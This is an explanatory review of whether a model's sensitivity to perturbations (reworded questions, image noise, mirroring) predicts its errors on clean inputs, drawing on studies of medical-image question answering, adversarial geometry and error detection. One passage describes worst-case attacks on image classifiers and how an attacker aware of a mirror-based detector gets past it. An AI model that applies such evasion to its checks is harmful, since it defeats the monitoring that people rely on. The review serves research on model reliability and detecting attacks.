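# Does sensitivity to perturbation predict a model's failures on unperturbed inputs?

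## The claim and how it can be tested

MedGemma 4B is a Google model that answers questions about medical images. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked it two questions about the same chest X-ray. The model answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes the lung collapse, so the two questions should have the same answer.

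Many kinds of machine-learning models can change their answers when someone slightly alters their inputs. A language model may answer differently when a user rewords a question, mistypes a word or changes the prompt's layout. An image classifier may change its label when someone adds a little noise to a photograph or mirrors it. A common claim is that this sensitivity exposes weaknesses that also cause a model's errors on unaltered inputs. If so, one could predict where a model is likely to fail by altering its inputs slightly and checking whether its answers change.

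Sensitivity is an attractive predictor because it can be measured without correct answers, or labels. Comparing MedGemma's two answers about the X-ray is enough to show that they differ, whereas checking whether it was right requires a radiologist's reading. Labels are expensive to collect, and they usually do not exist for the questions that users put to a working system. Developers can instead train a separate model to detect when the main one should not answer, but that takes a large amount of labelled data, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*.

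When a question and its rewording share one correct answer, two different replies mean that at least one is wrong, but they don't show which. If the X-ray does show a pneumothorax, MedGemma answered the original question correctly and got only the rewording wrong. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed on the original question, so the claim has to be about tendencies. It has three versions.

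The *per-input claim* is that a given model tends to be wrong on the inputs where perturbation changes its answer. A clinic that wants to pass doubtful X-rays to a radiologist needs only this claim. The *per-model claim* is that models whose answers change more often also make more errors on unperturbed inputs. A hospital choosing between two models, with no labelled X-rays of its own, would be relying on this claim. The *common-cause claim* is that one defect in a model produces both the changes and the errors. A developer who trains a model to answer consistently, hoping that it will also make fewer mistakes, is relying on this claim.

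### Terms and measures

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. For text, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts perturbations by the part of the prompt they affect: typos and split words, padding with spaces or quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrase. For images, the usual perturbations are noise, small shifts and mirroring. A *worst-case* or *adversarial* perturbation is found by searching for a change that makes the model fail, whereas a typo or a paraphrase arises without regard to the model. The *clean input* is the original input, and a *clean error* is a wrong answer to it.

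It is hard to guarantee that the correct answer stays the same after a rewording. The opening example may not meet this requirement, because "lung collapse" is also a name for another condition, atelectasis, in which lung tissue deflates. Sadanandan and Behzadan's own list of examples pairs the two terms. If a rewording alters the question, a model may be right to change its answer, so researchers screen their paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one language model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. They then kept a paraphrase only if a language-model judge rated it as having the same meaning and a second program classified each wording as implying the other. Human annotators checked a sample.

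*Sensitivity* is the share of perturbed versions of an input on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the clean input. If a model's answers to two of five paraphrases differ from its answer to the original question, its sensitivity on that question is 0.4. The model's overall sensitivity is the average over questions. Chen and colleagues use this formula for language models that learn a task from an instruction and a few worked examples in the prompt. They perturb the prompt by rewording the instruction or reordering the examples. Computing sensitivity does not require knowing the correct answers, so it could be used to predict errors without labeled data.

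Studies count flips differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan also count a question as flipped if *any* of its paraphrases changes the answer, and the share of flipped questions rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the same model would flip on 10% of questions with one paraphrase each and 41% with five. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only when both use the same counting rule and the same number of versions per question.

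*Consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer across versions of an input. Faghih and colleagues measure it in several ways, including whether a set of paraphrases gets at least two different verdicts and how likely two randomly chosen paraphrases are to get different ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for repeated runs of an identical task and treats rewording separately, as a matter of robustness. *Resampling* is asking the identical question several times with random decoding, so that the model may pick different words each time. Because answers can then vary even when the wording of the question is fixed, Faghih and colleagues turned the randomness off before comparing paraphrases. Neither kind of consistency implies accuracy. For example, a system that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency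 score on it under Rabanser and colleagues' formula for repeated runs.

*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. It is the usual baseline for predicting errors, since a model that assigns 51% to "yes" is presumably more likely to be wrong than one that assigns 99%. Scores that predict errors are commonly used for *selective prediction*, in which the model abstains on inputs where the score indicates a likely error. A stricter threshold for answering leaves fewer answers, but they are more accurate if the score predicts errors well.

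To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, it stays the same if a model's stated probabilities are all too high by the same amount.

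### An invented example

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It also answers one paraphrase of each question, and its answer changes on 250 of them.

| | Clean answer wrong | Clean answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Answer stays the same | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The per-input claim clearly holds here, since half of the flipping answers are wrong, against one in ten of the stable answers. The correlation between flipping and being wrong is (125 × 675 − 125 × 75) / √(250 × 750 × 200 × 800), or about 0.43, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The AUROC is computed over the 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. Only the wrong answer flips in 84,375 of them, only the right one flips in 9,375, and the remaining 66,250 are ties. Counting each tie as half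 gives an AUROC of about 0.73.

A correlation of 0.43, which many researchers would regard as respectable, is less impressive when flips are used as a warning system. Flagging every flip catches 125 of the 200 errors, or 62.5%, and half of the flags are false alarms. The other 75 are *stable errors*, which go unflagged because the model repeats the same wrong answer when the wording changes. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *The Model Says Walk* (2026), for example, six out of seven models advised walking to a nearby car wash under all six phrasings, although the car had to be there. If the invented model abstains on all 250 flips, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 90%, but it withholds 125 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. It may suit a system that drafts answers for a human to check, but hardly one whose users take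 every unflagged answer as safe.

Some published measures of brittleness could miss all 250 flips. Suppose that 125 of the flips are from right to wrong and 125 are from wrong to right. Accuracy is then 80% on both the originals and the paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as accuracy on the paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, and here that ratio would be 1. Romanou and colleagues instead split the variation in a model's results into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to wording. A question that the model gets right on a share *p* of its versions adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the wording part, which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and largest if it is right half the time. This measure would detect the flips. But like the accuracy ratio, it depends on whether answers are correct,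 so it needs the answer key that the predictor was supposed to make unnecessary. It also doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another.

To be useful, sensitivity must also add information beyond the model's own confidence. Suppose the 250 answers that flipped were also the 250 in which the invented model had the least confidence. Flips would still correlate with errors at 0.43, but they would have no practical value. Confidence would flag the same errors and false alarms from a single pass through the questions, while paraphrasing would require a second answer to each question and the work of writing and checking the paraphrases. To test whether sensitivity adds information, a study can ask whether flips still mark errors among answers given with equal confidence, or whether the two scores together catch more errors than confidence alone for the same number of flags. A weaker result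 would be enough for models that do not disclose their probabilities. The obvious comparison is then with resampling, which also needs no labels and does not require writing paraphrases.

### What would test each version

The per-input claim can be tested on a single model. The researcher perturbs a set of inputs, records how sensitive the model is to each, and uses labels to check whether its error rate on the unperturbed inputs is higher for the sensitive ones. Labels are needed once, to establish that the method works and to choose a threshold, even if the method is later used without them. The result may not carry over to a new task, where a different share of the errors may be stable under perturbation.

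Testing the per-model claim requires many models, all given the same inputs and perturbations. Evidence for the per-input claim does not show whether the per-model claim is true. In the invented example, a second model could also make 200 errors but flip on only 50 questions, 40 of which it answered wrong. Errors would be more common among flipped answers in both models, yet the first model would be five times as sensitive as the second and just as accurate. Conversely, weak models might flip more than strong ones, while flips within each model are equally common on right and wrong answers. Sensitivity would then help in choosing a model but not in deciding which of its answers to distrust.

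Comparisons across models can also mislead. A model that answers "no" to everything has a sensitivity of zero, whatever its accuracy. Milder bias toward one label is common enough that Chen and colleagues correct for it before measuring sensitivity. Models of different sizes from the same family share much of their design and training data, so they are not independent evidence. Arithmetic alone should also produce some association between sensitivity and error, because a model that answers two versions of the same question correctly gives the same answer both times.

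Neither kind of comparison can establish a common cause, however strong the correlation. For example, a model may be close to undecided about an X-ray with a very faint abnormality. A small change of wording can then tip its answer, and its answer to the clean question is often wrong for the same reason. Flips and errors occur together because the image is hard to read, even if the model has no defect in how it handles language. Removing its sensitivity to wording would not make the abnormality easier to see. Across models, size and quality of training could likewise make some models both steadier and more accurate. A badly written question can also produce both a flip and an apparent error without any fault in the model. Chen and colleagues describe their study of sensitivity and accuracy as "correlational but not causal" and leave the causal question to later experiments.

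To test whether sensitivity and ordinary failures have a common cause, an experiment has to change the suspected defect and then measure errors on unperturbed inputs. One way is to retrain a model to give the same answer to every version of an input, and compare it with a copy that received the same amount of extra training without this consistency requirement. Without that comparison, any gain might come from the extra training. Another way is to intervene inside the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan identified an internal feature of MedGemma whose activity differed between wordings, subtracted its contribution and checked whether the flipped answer changed back. They then suppressed the feature for every question and measured both accuracy and flips. The second step bears on whether there is a common cause, since the first concerns only what makes answers flip.

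If clean errors fall along with sensitivity, and the comparison is fair, that supports the common-cause claim. If sensitivity falls but the errors remain, the defect that caused the flips probably didn't cause the errors. Retraining could easily have this second result. For example, the invented model could learn to repeat its clean answer, right or wrong, on all 250 questions where it used to flip. Its sensitivity would then be zero, but it would still make 200 errors, and paraphrasing would no longer reveal any of them.

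## What theory says about sensitivity and error

Whether flips reveal a model's errors depends on where the errors lie relative to the places where its answer changes. An image with *n* pixel values is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and an image classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The surface where one label changes to another is a *decision boundary*. A perturbation moves the point slightly, and the label changes if the point ends up on the other side of a boundary.

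### From errors in noise to worst-case errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to connect errors on randomly corrupted images with errors caused by worst-case perturbations. They define the *error set*, *E*, as every point that the classifier labels wrongly. They assume that noise doesn't change the correct label, so a noisy picture of a cat is in *E* whenever the classifier calls it something else. The error rate in noise is then the share of an image's noisy copies that land in *E*, and the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error is the distance from the image to the nearest point of *E*.

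Take an image that the classifier gets right, and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Suppose also that the boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. The error set is then a *half-space*, meaning everything on the far side of a flat surface. Only the part of the noise that points straight at this surface can carry the image across, and that part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the surface is at distance *d*, a noisy copy crosses it with probability Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *t*. Writing μ for that probability and solving for *d* gives the formula in the paper:

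*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

*d* is the distance from the clean image to its nearest error, σ is the strength of the noise, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point that has a share μ of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. It is negative when μ is under one half, so the minus sign makes *d* positive.

In Ford and colleagues' worked case, a linear classifier is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original image. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, *n*, but the distance the noise moves the image does, and is typically about σ√*n*. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.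 In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would lie only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. A classifier with many inputs can therefore classify 99% of images correctly after large random changes and still fail under a tiny chosen one, even when its boundary is flat.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but individual images can be far from it. One network, given a picture of a panda with noise of σ = 0.08, classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of about 0.25. A search for a chosen wrong label found an error at 0.19, but a search for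 any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

More recent measurements also show that the flat boundary is an approximation. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) mapped the boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly. The boundaries were curved and close to the images in many directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly as the researchers added directions at right angles to those they had already searched. This contradicts an older idea that worst-case errors lie in isolated pockets.

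Ford and colleagues' other result holds for a boundary of any shape. It rests on the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which says that of all regions containing a fixed share of normally distributed points, a half-space has the fewest remaining points within any given distance of it. A half-space is therefore the most favourable shape for an error set. Even with that shape, if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean image could still be farther than that from the nearest error.

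Neither result concerns errors on clean images. The formula applies to an image the classifier already labels correctly, and μ measures errors on noisy copies of that image. Ford and colleagues connect worst-case robustness to accuracy on corrupted images, so they see no contradiction with reports that training against worst-case perturbations lowers accuracy on clean ones. They also cite proofs that a nonzero clean error rate limits how robust a classifier can be, but those proofs apply to simplified, artificial data distributions.

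Even the link between worst-case errors and errors in noise has an exception. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit network that other researchers had trained to resist worst-case perturbations. In strong noise it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The resistant network violates the assumption of a roughly flat boundary, probably because it had learned to round pixel values to black or white.

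### Why errors might lie where answers change

The formula still helps with the per-input claim, because μ is the image's sensitivity to noise. For a flat boundary, an image at distance *d* has sensitivity Φ(−*d*/σ) whether the model classifies it correctly or not. Sensitivity measures how close an input is to the model's boundary. A misclassified input lies between the model's boundary and the true boundary, where the correct answer changes. Errors will be sensitive if the two boundaries are close together.

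Suppose the model's boundary and the true boundary are flat and parallel, and the gap between them is half of σ. Every error lies in the gap, so it is at most half of σ from the model's boundary and has a sensitivity of at least Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Inputs at the same distances on the other side of the model's boundary are just as sensitive, but the model classifies them correctly. If inputs are spread evenly around the boundary, flagging every input with a sensitivity of 31% or more catches all the errors, but half of the flags are false alarms.

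If the gap widens to three times σ, half of the errors are more than 1.5σ from the model's boundary, where sensitivity is below 7%. The errors farthest from the boundary flip on about one noisy copy in 740, so a handful of perturbed copies would almost never reveal these stable errors. Sensitivity should therefore predict errors best when a model has learned roughly the right rule and goes wrong only in close cases, and should predict them badly when the model has learned a wrong rule that puts many errors far from its boundary.

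This is hard to check on photographs, because nobody can compute the true boundary between, say, cats and dogs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made up a task where they could. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, a formula with 1,200 random numbers generates each curve, and a program works out the correct label. To estimate an image's distance from the true boundary, they looked for the smallest change to those numbers that altered the correct label. They guided this search with a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that the estimate would be less likely to inherit the mistakes of the network under study.

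That network had trained on 66 million images and classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its errors were concentrated near the true boundary, with 53% of them within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of ordinary images. In many of the curves it wrongly labelled as not crossing, the crossing is also hard for a person to spot.

These figures imply that the network misclassified about one in ten images in this narrow zone and about one in 160 elsewhere. Flagging every image in the zone would predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.74 but miss nearly half of them. A user could not apply this flag, because it requires knowing the true boundary. Sensitivity can substitute for it only if the model's own boundary is close to the true one, which is plausible after 66 million training images. The same kind of network reached only 89.35% accuracy when trained on about 33,000 distinct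 images, and its additional errors may not have been near the true boundary.

### Which perturbations could be informative

Worst-case errors showed a very different pattern in the same experiment. When Kindermans and Staats searched for damaging pixel changes small enough to be very hard to see, the network's accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%. The images on which the search succeeded were about as far from the true boundary as ordinary images, and many had obvious crossings. Knowing that an image has such a perturbation therefore barely helps to predict whether it is a close case.

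The researchers then searched only among changes to the numbers that generate the curve. The generating process could have produced every perturbed image, and the program recomputed each image's correct label. Across the nine sizes of change they tried, accuracy fell no lower than 94.8%, so the restriction removed more than 90% of the worst-case errors. The remaining errors were closer to the true boundary than typical images, but not as close as the network's ordinary errors. Larger changes did not lower accuracy further, partly because they often made the image easier to classify.

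Doubling the resolution of the images raised the network's accuracy on clean images to 99.59%, but it also made the network more vulnerable to worst-case changes in their pixels.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele had earlier found a similar split between models in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They trained classifiers of letters, clothing and other images on 250 to 40,000 examples, so that some were much more accurate than others. When they searched only among realistic images, they found fewer failures in the more accurate classifiers. When they allowed any small change to the pixels, they found failures about equally often whatever the classifier's error rate, unless training had included worst-case perturbations. The link between accuracy and failures on realistic images was weaker for clothing, where they had to approximate the set of realistic images with a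 generative model and the perturbed images resembled ordinary errors less closely.

A likely reason for the split is that a classifier trains only on realistic images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Its labels elsewhere are largely accidental. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how much of that space a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to each class. By one measure, the natural images in a class vary along about 10 dimensions, whereas the images the network confidently puts in that class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Most of those images look like noise to a person. Each class's region fills so much of the space that it passes close to almost any image, so a small change to an image is usually enough to give it a wrong label.

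Salvatore and colleagues' network classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but a standard set of searches for worst-case perturbations could make it misclassify all of them. A test that predicts an error whenever these searches succeed would flag every correct answer, so its AUROC could not exceed 0.5, even if it flagged every wrong answer too. The size of the smallest damaging change, or the distance to the decision boundary, might still differ between right and wrong answers, so a graded score could do better. Even this distance looks unpromising for comparing models, because Paiton and colleagues found that it depended much more on the training method than on test accuracy, although their main comparison covered only two network designs.

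The most promising perturbations therefore turn one realistic input into another, such as a slight shift of a photograph or a rewording that another user might have typed. If such a change flips the answer, the input may well be a close case. Random pixel noise is less clearly useful because, although it isn't chosen to make the model fail, it can still produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

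It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary data. Kindermans and Staats used about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a rule determined each label. A photograph in ImageNet can have several defensible labels. For example, one shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

### A limit for reworded questions

For language, sensitivity can be related to accuracy without measuring distances between sentences. The following bound is derived here, not taken from the cited literature. Consider a question with one correct answer, and all the equivalent ways someone might word it. A "random wording" is one drawn with probability proportional to how common it is. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to a random wording, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

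Two wordings drawn independently both get answer *a* with probability *p*ₐ². The probability *c* that they get the same answer, whatever it is, is the sum of these squares:

*c* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

The correct answer's term in this sum is *p*², where *p* is the probability that the model answers a random wording correctly. No other term is negative, so *p*² is at most *c*, and *p* is at most √*c*. If the clean wording is itself a random draw from the equivalent wordings, the probability that the model answers it correctly is also *p*, and therefore at most √*c*.

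The chance that a model's clean answer is right can't exceed the square root of its agreement, which is the probability that two random wordings of the question get the same answer. An agreement of 0.25 limits that chance to 50%, 0.5 limits it to 71%, and 0.9 limits it to 95%. Likewise, accuracy on a whole test can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. The invented model in the previous section changed its answer on 25% of questions when given one paraphrase of each, so its agreement was 0.75. That allows an accuracy of up to 87%, and its actual accuracy was 80%.

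With many wordings of each question, we can set a stricter limit. The correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so *p* is at most the share of wordings that get the most common one. Faghih and colleagues report this share and call it the mode share. The √*c* limit needs less data, because two wordings per question are enough to estimate the average agreement over a large test. For yes-or-no questions, agreement gives a tighter limit than √*c*, because there is only one wrong answer. Agreement of 0.5 then means that the model gives each answer to half of the wordings, so its chance of being right is exactly 50%.

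The bound fails if the clean wording is not a random draw. The clearest case is a model that has memorised the published wording of benchmark questions and their answers. It could answer every clean question correctly but give scattered answers to every rewording, so agreement would be low. Published wordings can also be easier for other reasons, for instance because the question writers took care to make them clear.

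Faghih and colleagues found this on at least one benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models did better on the original wording than on the average wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, some models did better on the original wording and others did worse. Adding the advantage of the original wording to √*c* makes the limit valid again, but measuring that advantage requires labels.

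The bound also fails if the wordings are not equivalent. Suppose that half of the supposed paraphrases of a question ask something else, with a different correct answer. A model that always answers correctly would then agree with itself only half the time, and the formula would wrongly cap its accuracy at 71%. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, notes more generally that paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical, and carry different amounts of information.

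Even when its assumptions hold, the bound only limits how high accuracy can be, so a model with high agreement can still have low accuracy. For example, the model from the previous section that answers "no" to everything has a *c* of 1, so the bound allows an accuracy of up to 100%. Its actual accuracy is the share of inputs whose correct answer is "no", which could be zero.

Some real models come close to this. Faghih and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, the short factual questions of SimpleQA and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The model declined to answer about 97% of the time and was right on 0.4% of the original questions. Its grade varied across wordings on only 5% of questions. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, was right on 38.3%, and its grade varied on 30%. Ranking these two models by stability would put the worse one first. Declining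 to answer is less harmful than giving a wrong answer, but stable answers can also be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on picking out the genes that passed a statistical threshold. The models usually returned the same list when given the same prompt again, but some lists shared no genes with the output of a standard statistical program.

The bound even allows errors within a single model to have lower sensitivity, on the whole, than right answers. A model might have firm misconceptions about 50 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to every wording of them. If it answered 90% of wordings correctly on the other 50, it would get 45 of the clean versions right and 5 wrong. With many rewordings of each question, sensitivity would be about 0.1 for the 45 right answers, about 0.9 or more for the 5 unstable errors, and zero for the 50 stable errors. Only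 5 of the 55 errors would then have higher sensitivity than the right answers. Sensitivity would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.09, and an answer that changed under some rewordings would be more likely to be right than one that never changed.

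## Image by image: do unstable classifications tend to be wrong?

Image classifiers make more errors on images whose predicted labels change easily under perturbation, but a classifier's confidence usually predicts its errors better than this instability does. Researchers can show this with labelled images, without knowing where the true boundary between classes lies.

### Comparing an image with its mirror image

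A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label and outputs the most probable one. A perturbation can shift these probabilities a lot without changing the output, so the size of the shift measures sensitivity more finely than a count of changed labels. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) uses the size of the shift to detect errors, and *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) extends the method to images deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

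The simplest version runs the classifier on an image and again on its mirror image. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the labels for the original, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are those for the copy, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them is

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + …

*D* is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the classifier gives an image 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog". If the mirror image gets 65% and 35%, *D* is about 0.006. If it gets 40% and 60%, *D* is about 0.18. The detector rejects the image as likely misclassified when *D* is above a threshold. The method requires two runs of the classifier and no retraining.

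Bahat and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a network that classified 81% of images correctly. Divergence detected the network's errors on unperturbed images with an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.842 for confidence. The corresponding scores were 0.814 and 0.806 on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 0.835 and 0.834 on CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs in 100 classes. Unstable outputs therefore tend to be wrong, but the second run improved on confidence by at most 0.01. Confidence did better on two classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned with worst-case perturbations, scoring 0.813 against 0.801 for divergence on STL-10, and 0.842 against 0.825 on CIFAR-100.

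The choice of perturbation also mattered. On STL-10, Bahat and Shakhnarovich got an AUROC of 0.809 from mirroring but only 0.708 from removing colour. Colour often helps to identify an object, so a classifier's output may reasonably change when the colour is removed.

Attacked images were much easier to detect. Bahat and colleagues added worst-case perturbations to images, then compared the classifier's probabilities for each attacked image with those for its mirror image. The AUROC was 0.966 on ImageNet, and 0.936 and 0.976 for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. A likely reason is that the attacker tunes the pixel changes to one exact image, so they stop working when the image is mirrored. Ordinary errors don't depend on such changes, so success at detecting attacks is poor evidence that the method detects errors on clean images. The method also worked well only when the attacker was unaware of it.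 With the threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary images, an attacker who knew about the mirror test got past it every time. Exaggerating the differences between the probabilities before comparing them cut the attacker's success rate to 53%, and the attacks that still succeeded needed visible changes to the image.

### Training a detector on several copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors. Its input was the classifier's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, for the original image and five altered copies: mirrored, blurred, greyscale, with higher contrast and with adjusted brightness. They sorted the labels by their scores on the original image and kept only the top few, so the input showed how the scores were distributed but not which labels they belonged to. They trained the network on images that the classifier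 had not trained on, each marked as correctly or wrongly classified. This method needs labelled data, so it loses the main advantage of sensitivity, which can be measured without labels.

The researchers also trained the detector on the original image's scores alone, to find out what the copies contributed. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on unperturbed images. The confidence figure for ImageNet comes from the 2019 paper, which used the same network and reports the same result for the full detector.

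| Test set | Confidence | Detector, original only | Detector, original and five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

On ImageNet, the altered copies accounted for only 0.009 of the 0.033 gain, although they required running the classifier six times instead of once. Most of the gain came from using more of the classifier's output for the unaltered image, such as the scores of the next most likely classes, rather than the top probability alone.

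On STL-10 the proportions were reversed, and the copies supplied about four fifths of the gain, possibly because the output for an ImageNet image already contains more information. The detector used the top 20 of 1,000 scores on ImageNet and the top five of ten on STL-10. The classifiers also differed in design and accuracy, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

### Averaging the copies

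Two years later, the same two researchers revised their earlier work in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020). They averaged the probability of the predicted label over the original image and 13 to 40 altered copies, instead of measuring disagreement. Running a classifier on altered copies and pooling the results is called *test-time augmentation*.

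Averaging a classifier's outputs and measuring their disagreement can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 55% on an image and on every perturbed copy. A divergence test would rate the answer as reliable because the output never changes, but an averaging test would rate it as doubtful because the average is only 55%.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich scored each method's ranking of answers from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (perfect). Averaging raised the score from 86.2 to 87.3 for their strongest ImageNet classifier, and from 69.0 to 83.9 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. If users accept errors in 1% of the answers they receive, averaging could let the SVHN classifier answer 56% of images instead of 17%. On ImageNet, it would increase the share of images answered by only 1.7 percentage points. Plain confidence was unusually poor on SVHN, which left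 more room for improvement.

The researchers chose the copies for each dataset by testing them on a small labelled sample. Mirroring works for most photographs but not for digits. When they took the classifier's confidence from mirrored house numbers alone, the score was 39, compared with 68 for the originals. Averaging can also do harm. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) examined averaging on small images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The method depends on the assumption that the mean prediction over the copies is close to the prediction for the original, and the study found that this assumption failed systematically.

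### A direct test against confidence

In the largest direct comparison, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026), Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on photographs and retinal scans. They made six copies of each image, each with one mild change: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur or JPEG compression. *Label stability* is the share of the six copies that the model labels the same as the original, or one minus sensitivity. They also computed a combined score, the average of label stability and a measure of how little the model's confidence changed.

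| Classifiers | Evaluations | Confidence | Label stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new final layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.700 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers with a new final layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.707 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.781 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied networks, tested on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
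| Sets of five final layers on one network | 36 | 0.851 | 0.678 | 0.786 |

The figures are AUROCs for predicting errors on unperturbed images. In every row, label stability scores well above 0.5, which supports the claim that unstable classifications tend to be wrong, but well below confidence. The combined score comes closer to confidence because it includes changes in confidence that are too small to change the label. On average, it still scored lower than confidence in all five groups, although it needed seven runs per image and took 8 to 15 times as long.

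A weaker predictor can still be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. Kalita and Singh therefore looked at images that the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence, about 600 per evaluation, of which about 15 were errors. Label stability was no better than guessing at identifying these errors, with an AUROC of 0.508. They also built a statistical model that predicted errors from confidence and the gap between the two highest logits. Adding label stability to this model raised its AUROC by 0.001.

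The changes may have been too mild to show how close some images came to flipping, but stronger changes made the predictions of error worse. In the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the combined score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five strengths to 0.755 at the strongest.

Averaging also did better when Kalita and Singh tried both methods on the thirteen varied networks, using mirrored and shifted copies. The share of copies with the same label had an AUROC of 0.742, while the average confidence over the copies reached 0.865, the same as confidence on the original alone. In the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, average confidence reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original alone. Copies can therefore improve error detection, but mainly by giving a steadier estimate of confidence.

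### Why a changed label adds so little

Kalita and Singh explain the overlap with confidence through the *margin*, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Suppose the logits for an image are 5.0 for "cat" and 4.2 for "dog", so the margin is 0.8. For the label to change to "dog", a perturbation has to raise the score for "dog" by at least 0.8 relative to the score for "cat". In general, let Δ be the list of changes in all the logits and ‖Δ‖ its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by equal amounts, here 0.4 each, which gives a length of about 0.57. A label can therefore change only if

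margin ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

Wrongly classified images flip more often mainly because they have smaller margins, which can be measured without any perturbation. Flips can add information beyond the margin only if wrongly classified images respond differently to perturbation from correctly classified ones with the same margin. The researchers sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the average size of the logit changes separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Label stability, which also depends on the direction of the changes, reached only 0.535.

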